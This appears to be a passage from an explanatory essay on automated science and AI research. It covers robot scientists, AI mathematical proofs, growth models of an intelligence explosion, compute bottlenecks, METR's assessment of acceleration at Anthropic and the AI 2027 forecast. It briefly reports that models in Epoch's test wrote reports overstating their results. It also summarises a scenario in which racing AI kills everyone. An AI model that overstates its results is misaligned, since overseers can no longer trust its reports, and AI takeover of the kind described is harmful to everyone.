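A negative result would have lowered it to about 3%. A machine that only proposes hypotheses never makes this correction.

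A robot scientist called Adam had already gone through the cycle two years before IBM's announcement. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) describe having Adam look for the yeast genes that produce certain enzymes. Adam had a database of knowledge about yeast, a freezer of yeast strains and a set of laboratory robots. It proposed candidate genes, designed experiments to test them, grew the yeast and interpreted the results. According to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers then checked its conclusions with their own experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously.

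People chose the question and, as the University of Cambridge explains, helped to build the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from, and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam could propose, test and revise hypotheses, but only of a kind that its designers had prepared for, so it could not have judged the enzymes uninteresting and studied something else.

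Later systems have had the same limitation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes several systems that found new algorithms or mathematical constructions, including Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator scores them. These systems depend on a person to formulate the problem and supply a way to score answers with little computation.

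### Google's Co-Scientist

Language models have removed one of Adam's limits, because they can propose hypotheses on almost any subject. In Google's Co-Scientist, a researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticize them, rank them and rework the best ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that experiments supported some of the results. The system suggested ways to treat liver scarring, and some of the drugs researchers tested reduced signs of scarring in small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. In another case, its explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched one that biologists had reached through experiments but had not published.

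These results are good evidence that the system can propose hypotheses worth testing, but weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the cycle. The agents criticized and revised their ideas by argument, but people chose the goals, picked which proposals to pursue and did the laboratory work. In the bacteria case, the biologists also asked an unusually good question, since they knew it had an interesting answer.

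The paper describes Co-Scientist as capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that its proposals get better as it spends more compute criticizing and reworking them. The system is not designing a better AI, so this is not the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion.

Testing is especially important because language models can make a bad hypothesis sound convincing. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses about radiation biology from another system, Kosmos, for example by checking whether randomly chosen genes would predict a result just as well. One hypothesis held up well, one remained uncertain and one failed.

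### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a task more directly. It puts a player into a series of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. If pressing a key moves a red block and also opens a door, the player might hypothesize that the block opened the door. The player can test this by moving the block back to see whether the door closes, and drop the idea if it doesn't.

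*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of games in March. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

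The difference of almost 30 points between the two setups shows how much can depend on the software around a model. Developers had also had eight months to train models for this sort of game, so some of the improvement may have come from that training and some from a better ability to learn during play. Even so, a score of 79% on the standard setup is strong evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules by experiment. A model can do well without remembering anything from one game to the next, so the score is not evidence of lasting learning. The games are also much tidier than science. Their rules are fixed, each action gets an immediate response, and there is always a way to win.

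### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The most impressive results are in mathematics. A conjecture is a hypothesis that mathematicians have not yet proved or refuted. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

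Bernhard Riemann had supplied the hypothesis, so in this case the machine helped to settle a human idea. But finding a proof of that length involves guessing many intermediate claims, trying to prove them and abandoning the ones that fail, which is much the same cycle on a smaller scale. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

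In other cases the answer surprised experts, so the system was doing more than confirming what they already believed. Mathematicians had spent decades looking for the fastest way to multiply large tables of numbers called matrices. For two *n*-by-*n* matrices, they had reduced the number of steps to about *n* to the power 2.37, and many expected the true exponent to be 2. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

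*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026 by a writer called djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This is some evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which can refute a conjecture without much theory.

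It is harder to say how much people contributed overall. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). People had also chosen nearly all of these problems and built the theory around them, often over many decades.

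Mathematics suits machines partly because proofs are quick to check. Lean can reject a faulty step at once, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work. A biologist, by contrast, may wait weeks for an experiment, and an AI researcher may have to train a large model to test a new training method.

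## Would AI that does AI research keep speeding up?

If AI took over AI research, progress would keep speeding up only if the research effort grew faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, uses a toy example. A computer runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes them three months. If the one after that needs 18 papers, it takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If instead the second doubling needs only three papers and the third needs four and a half, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month, so progress is speeding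 up. In general, progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it needs fewer than twice as many.

Economists use a more general version of this idea. Let *S* be the level of AI software, which here means everything that improves AI apart from more compute, including algorithms, data and training methods. Let *L* be the amount of research labor, and *k* a constant. Then

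growth rate of *S* = *k* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of software halves its growth rate when labor stays the same.

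While people do the research, *L* depends mostly on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, *L* grows in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually compare the two with the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

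Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, this factor is 0.87 if *r* is 1.2 and 1.15 if *r* is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 26 days | 30 days | 34 days |
| Third | 23 days | 30 days | 40 days |
| Tenth | 9 days | 30 days | 104 days |
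| First ten together | 174 days | 300 days | 605 days |

In the first column, the doubling times never add up to more than 232 days, however many doublings there are, so under the formula software becomes infinitely efficient within eight months. In reality, some limit would prevent this. In the last column, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes more than 150 times as efficient within a year. Software can therefore improve greatly and quickly even when *r* is below 1, although progress can't keep speeding up.

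The ratio also doesn't determine how sharply the pace changes. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1, so in their calculation each doubling at *r* = 0.7 takes 35% longer than the last. If they had set β to 1 instead, each would take 23% longer.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, because the formula also applies to human researchers. If the research workforce doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, efficiency doubles twice each time the workforce doubles, so *r* is about 2.

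Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson give vision the most weight and say Epoch's preliminary figure for language models was as high or higher.

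These numbers are shaky. The average ability of researchers may have changed as a field grew. Most of the studies measured how much compute it takes to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run a system. Researchers also had increasing amounts of compute for experiments over the same years. If some of the progress came from that compute, dividing all the progress by the growth in researchers overstates their productivity.

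Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) builds a forecast on such estimates. It starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labor. With compute held fixed, the model gives about a 60% chance that the company would then make more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent rate, half of which the model attributes to software. Since only software improves in the simulation, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

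Forethought also puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%, which follows almost directly from the range it chose for *r*. It assumes *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6 and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.2 would cut that to 44%. Tadepalli's simulations, which treat capability and efficiency separately, also give close to even odds of acceleration.

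Much of the forecast comes from the initial jump, though, rather than from later acceleration. Forethought's median assumption is that software improves eight times as fast once AI replaces the researchers. If that pace continued, the company would make eight years' worth of software progress in the first year, which counts as four years of overall progress. The estimate of the jump is based partly on a survey of five researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become two to twenty times as fast.

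The model also has *r* fall as software approaches the physical limit of efficiency. Starting from the median of 1.2, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. Forethought guesses that the limit is between a million and ten million billion times the starting efficiency. At the low end, acceleration in the median case would stop after a tenfold improvement, and progress would then gradually slow. Forethought describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put much faith in the exact figures.

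### Could a shortage of compute stop it?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models, and this takes compute. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and the number of computers stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for compute.

Economists describe how far one input can make up for another with a constant-elasticity formula. If *C* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* and *C* both count as 1 today, the total research input is

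*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The ½ coefficients give the two inputs equal weight. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ = −0.2, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks toward zero as labor grows without limit, and *R* approaches (½)^(−5) = 32. So even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make research at most 32 times faster.

| Increase in labor, with compute fixed | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
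|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 900 times | 30 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32 times | 2 times |

Small increases in labor have similar effects in the first two columns, so it's hard to tell from past experience which column is right. The difference matters only when labor has increased far more than compute, which has never happened. Forethought assumes the first column is right and calls this assumption important.

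A bottleneck also makes acceleration harder to sustain. At first, a 1% increase in labor raises the research input by 0.5%, so progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 2. With ρ = −0.2, once labor has grown 900-fold, another 1% raises the input by only 0.2%, and the threshold for λ/β rises to almost 5. Forethought's median of 1.2 for *r* is not directly comparable with these thresholds, because it already includes a downward adjustment for compute and an upward one for AI systems becoming more able as well as more numerous.

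Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Enough labor can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. Their first estimate was well above 1. It fell to around zero when they accounted for researchers wanting to run experiments close to the size of the leading models, which keep getting bigger. The data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough.

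Experiments on small models may not be enough. Epoch AI has pointed out that some innovations help only at large scale. For example, a new network design might do slightly worse than the old one in a small model but far better in a model a thousand times larger. A company that tested its ideas only on small models would reject the design, however many researchers it had.

Defenders of the forecast reply that the same compute would support more research than the objection assumes. Eth and Davidson argue that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers would run more experiments each year. AIs doing the research might also choose their experiments better and make fewer mistakes that waste a run. Forethought cites interviews in which human AI researchers said that with a tenth of their compute they would work about 40% more slowly. The formula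 with equal weights and ρ = −0.2 predicts a slowdown of 72%, so these researchers think compute matters less than the formula implies. But they were guessing about a tenfold cut, and the forecast involves a far greater imbalance between research labor and compute.

Training time is a separate obstacle, because a company may need months to train each new AI system before it can be used for research. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient training to shorten this wait. Forethought ran a version of its model in which companies use some of their software progress to speed up training, and reached the same overall conclusion.

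### METR's measurements at Anthropic

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to measure the speed-up directly. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data on its own research. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training and compute, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not use the unreleased models.

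METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team reached this conclusion, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main statistical evidence of a speedup comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data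 about equally well.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain. If that is right, AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little of the research on its own.

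Part of the change may have come from reasoning models rather than coding agents. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On the public version of the index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced them. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later. Coding agents were not good enough to explain the first speed-up, so it is odd to credit them with a second one that looks so similar. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three out of four measures and that reasoning models seemed to be responsible.

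METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. Its case for AI is stronger for the months since, partly because it had scores for newer models that the public had not seen. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 without those scores. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. Even on that reading, progress has become faster, but less of the gain comes from a lasting change.

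The redactions make it hard to choose between these explanations. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that the details could help other developers speed up. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. METR wrote that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

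### Why employees' own estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment, it thought AI probably did make developers faster by then, but it could not measure by how much, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and because it could not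 reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Even accurate answers would not measure how fast the company improves its models. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But each experiment still needs compute, and many of the extra ideas may be poor. A similar objection came up when Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer research speed from the amount of code Anthropic produces. If programmers can test more product ideas but find good ones only as often as before, the amount of code will grow much more than the products improve. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his modeling assumptions.

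Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains, in which case their answers are weak evidence about bottlenecks. If the twelvefold estimate were accurate, it would count against an explosion. In the formula for compute, with equal weights and compute fixed, multiplying labor by 12 doubles the pace of research if ρ is about −0.8. At that value, even unlimited labor would make research at most 2.4 times as fast, so Anthropic would already have most of the speed-up it could ever get.

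### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, with a caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

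Anthropic said on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the statement is partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

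OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called *pretraining*, and then use other methods to bring out particular skills. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model gives on average about 10% more probability to the piece of text that actually comes next.

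OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts pretraining loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

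The contrast is so large partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. OpenAI improved them mainly through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

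The sudden fall in 2026 may have happened because OpenAI caught up on work it had neglected. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute. This fits the timing described by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called a model from around March the product of two years of research. OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

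The measurement may also be less exact than it looks. OpenAI tested the models on a small collection of its own code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but only weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He compares this to mathematics, where an upgraded model began to answer long-standing questions one after another.

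### Can AI do the research on its own?

The feedback loop in the growth model requires AI to do all the research, including choosing what to try. Tests of this have had much less impressive results than the overall speed-up at Anthropic.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Neither model had seen the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

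Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that the researchers behind them had not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected the results in both cases. This is a small sample, and the models have improved since, but the agents showed the same weakness in both tests. They could write the code and run the experiments but were poor at working out what was worth trying, or at judging whether they had succeeded.

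AI does far better when a task has a clear answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. METR's index at Anthropic also consists of well-specified tasks, so the models may have improved less at open-ended research than on the index.

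Ramez Naam makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of benchmark tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in everyday work. The length of tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

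### What a doubled pace tells us about r

METR's finding is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, at least while people direct it. It doesn't show whether *r* is above 1, because a company could double its pace either way.

Suppose that with AI's help a company now does 16 times as much research work, and its software has become four times as efficient. According to the growth model, the pace of progress has changed by a factor of 16^λ × 4^(−β). If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the pace has doubled and *r* is 1.33. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, the pace has also doubled, but *r* is 0.86. If the company then let AI do all of the research on fixed compute, progress would accelerate in the first case and slow down in the second. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing how much research work and software efficiency had each increased, and METR could not publish reliable figures for either.

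The doubling also took place while Anthropic was adding compute and people were still doing an essential part of the work. More compute can keep progress fast even if *r* is below 1. People may also be slowing progress for now, in which case automating their work could produce a further jump. METR lists more automation as one reason its estimate might prove too low.

Another difficulty is that a benchmark index does not measure *S*. If each point on the index takes the same percentage improvement in software, gaining points twice as fast means software is growing twice as fast. But the index understates growth if later points take larger improvements, and overstates it if they take smaller ones.

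The best evidence about *r* would come from what happens after the jump. With AI doing all the research and compute held fixed, each doubling of software efficiency would take less time than the last if *r* was above 1, and more time if it was below 1. METR saw signs that some growth rates at Anthropic had recently risen again, but the signs covered only a few months, and METR could not publish the details. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, *r* could become measurable fairly soon, though the feedback loop would already be running by then.

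## How fast society could change

Even a superintelligence would change little if nobody used it. Suppose an AI designs a much better battery. Before the battery changes how people travel, engineers have to make and test samples, a company has to build a factory, regulators have to approve the new cars, and drivers have to replace the ones they own. The claim that more capable machines would change society therefore also assumes that there is enough compute to use them widely, that physical work and experiments keep up with the thinking, and that laws, employers and customers allow it. Some changes need much less. An AI that prepares tax returns could reach millions of people within weeks through a website, if it can legally file them.

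### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what that would be like, they compress 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929.

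The argument for rapid change is based on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI systems of that ability can grow 25-fold in a year. This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow roughly as fast as the number of AI systems.

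MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years, which is close to doubling every year. A rough check gives a similar answer. If human effort kept growing by 4% a year, a century of it would total about 1,240 times the first year's work. Effort that doubles every year totals 1,023 times the first year's work in only ten years. The comparison holds even though discoveries get harder, because the same discoveries are equally hard on both schedules.

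Duplicated work increases the research effort needed. If quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace (λ = ½ in the growth formula), effort has to grow tens of thousands of times. But even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, where training runs have stopped getting bigger and there is no software feedback loop, effort grows ten million times in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

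They accept that research also needs equipment, experiments and trials, which would not multiply so quickly. But they argue that fast progress in fields like mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

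This allowance is the weakest part of the argument. If thinking can't fully replace experiments, extra thinking eventually stops helping, and requiring ten times more thinking doesn't account for that. If experiments take the place of compute in the formula for labor and compute, unlimited thinking makes research up to 32 times faster when ρ is −0.2, which would be enough, but only twice as fast when ρ is −1.

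Averaging progress across fields is also a less useful measure of social change than it seems. A century of progress in mathematics would raise the average, but most people would not notice it if hospitals and building sites stayed the same. In 2026, AI settled dozens of the best-known open problems in mathematics within six months, with little visible effect on daily life.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical work to speed up eventually, through what they call an industrial explosion. Robots would build factories that make more robots, so human workers would no longer limit production. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but expect better AI to improve the control and mass production to cut the cost. The price of solar panels per watt, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a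 fairly gradual start because people would still have to build the first good robots.

They do not expect human decision-making to keep up. If technology sped up while people kept thinking at their usual pace, it would be like living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

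### Weak links

Economists call the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes a weak link. Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring out a new hearing aid: 90 for design, programming and paperwork, and ten for testing it with patients. If AI makes the first 90 days' work instantaneous, the hearing aid still takes ten days, so the whole process is only ten times faster, however clever the AI becomes.

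In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI does | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Computers made arithmetic almost free, but the economy did not grow in proportion, because people need many things besides arithmetic. When one kind of work gets cheap, people can end up spending a smaller share of their money on it, and growth then depends more on the work that is still expensive.

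The usual reply is that AI may take over the remaining work too. If simulations replace nine of the ten days of testing, the hearing aid takes one day, and the process is a hundred times faster than at the start. Automating those nine days speeds up the process tenfold, as much as automating the first 90 did. An economy could therefore change slowly for years while AI takes over most of the work, then very quickly as it takes over the last few steps.

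Some steps would be hard to remove, though. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. AI might one day predict the result well enough to replace the trial, but a regulator would have to accept the prediction. Other steps are slow on purpose. Courts, for example, give each side time to prepare its case.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

The best-known forecast of very fast change is by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain:

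- **Early 2026:** AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster.
- **Late 2026:** AI starts to take jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work. The stock market has risen 30% over the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.
- **January 2027:** A new model, which OpenBrain trains continuously, can triple the pace of algorithmic progress. China steals it the next month.
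- **March 2027:** OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer. It runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because programming is only part of research.
- **Rest of 2027:** AI takes over the research and reaches superintelligence.

The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether the developers slow down or race. If they race, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

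In the AI 2027 scenario, society changes surprisingly little during the intelligence explosion itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that companies would probably keep their best models for research instead of selling them. Superintelligence would arrive in an otherwise ordinary world, and only then start automating it. On this view, slow adoption of today's AI is weak evidence about how quickly a superintelligence could change things, and economic statistics could not refute the scenario until very late.

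The authors did not all expect events to move this fast. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of the possibilities would be slower. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions:

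| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo's median) | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence (the team's new forecast) | 2034 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers (Kokotajlo's median) | mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's researchers (the whole team) | 2027 |

The April 2026 date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved it forward from late 2029. Replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers, so the forecast changed more between April and November than the dates suggest.

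In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that, for the predictions it could measure, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the best model had scored 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% came mostly from measures like benchmark scores and data center construction, and that AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This shortfall was serious because the whole scenario depends on that contribution.

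By November, AI's contribution seemed to have caught up with the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's finding at Anthropic to mean that AI alone had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast, and put this five months ahead of the scenario. The original scenario assumed that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. On that assumption, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario's figure for algorithms at the end of 2026 was 1.9.

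They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to build AI researchers it would choose over the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The new forecast depends heavily on METR's measurement, which is uncertain and hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. That is a good reason to change the model, but also a reason to be wary of the new dates, which have medians from February 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method.

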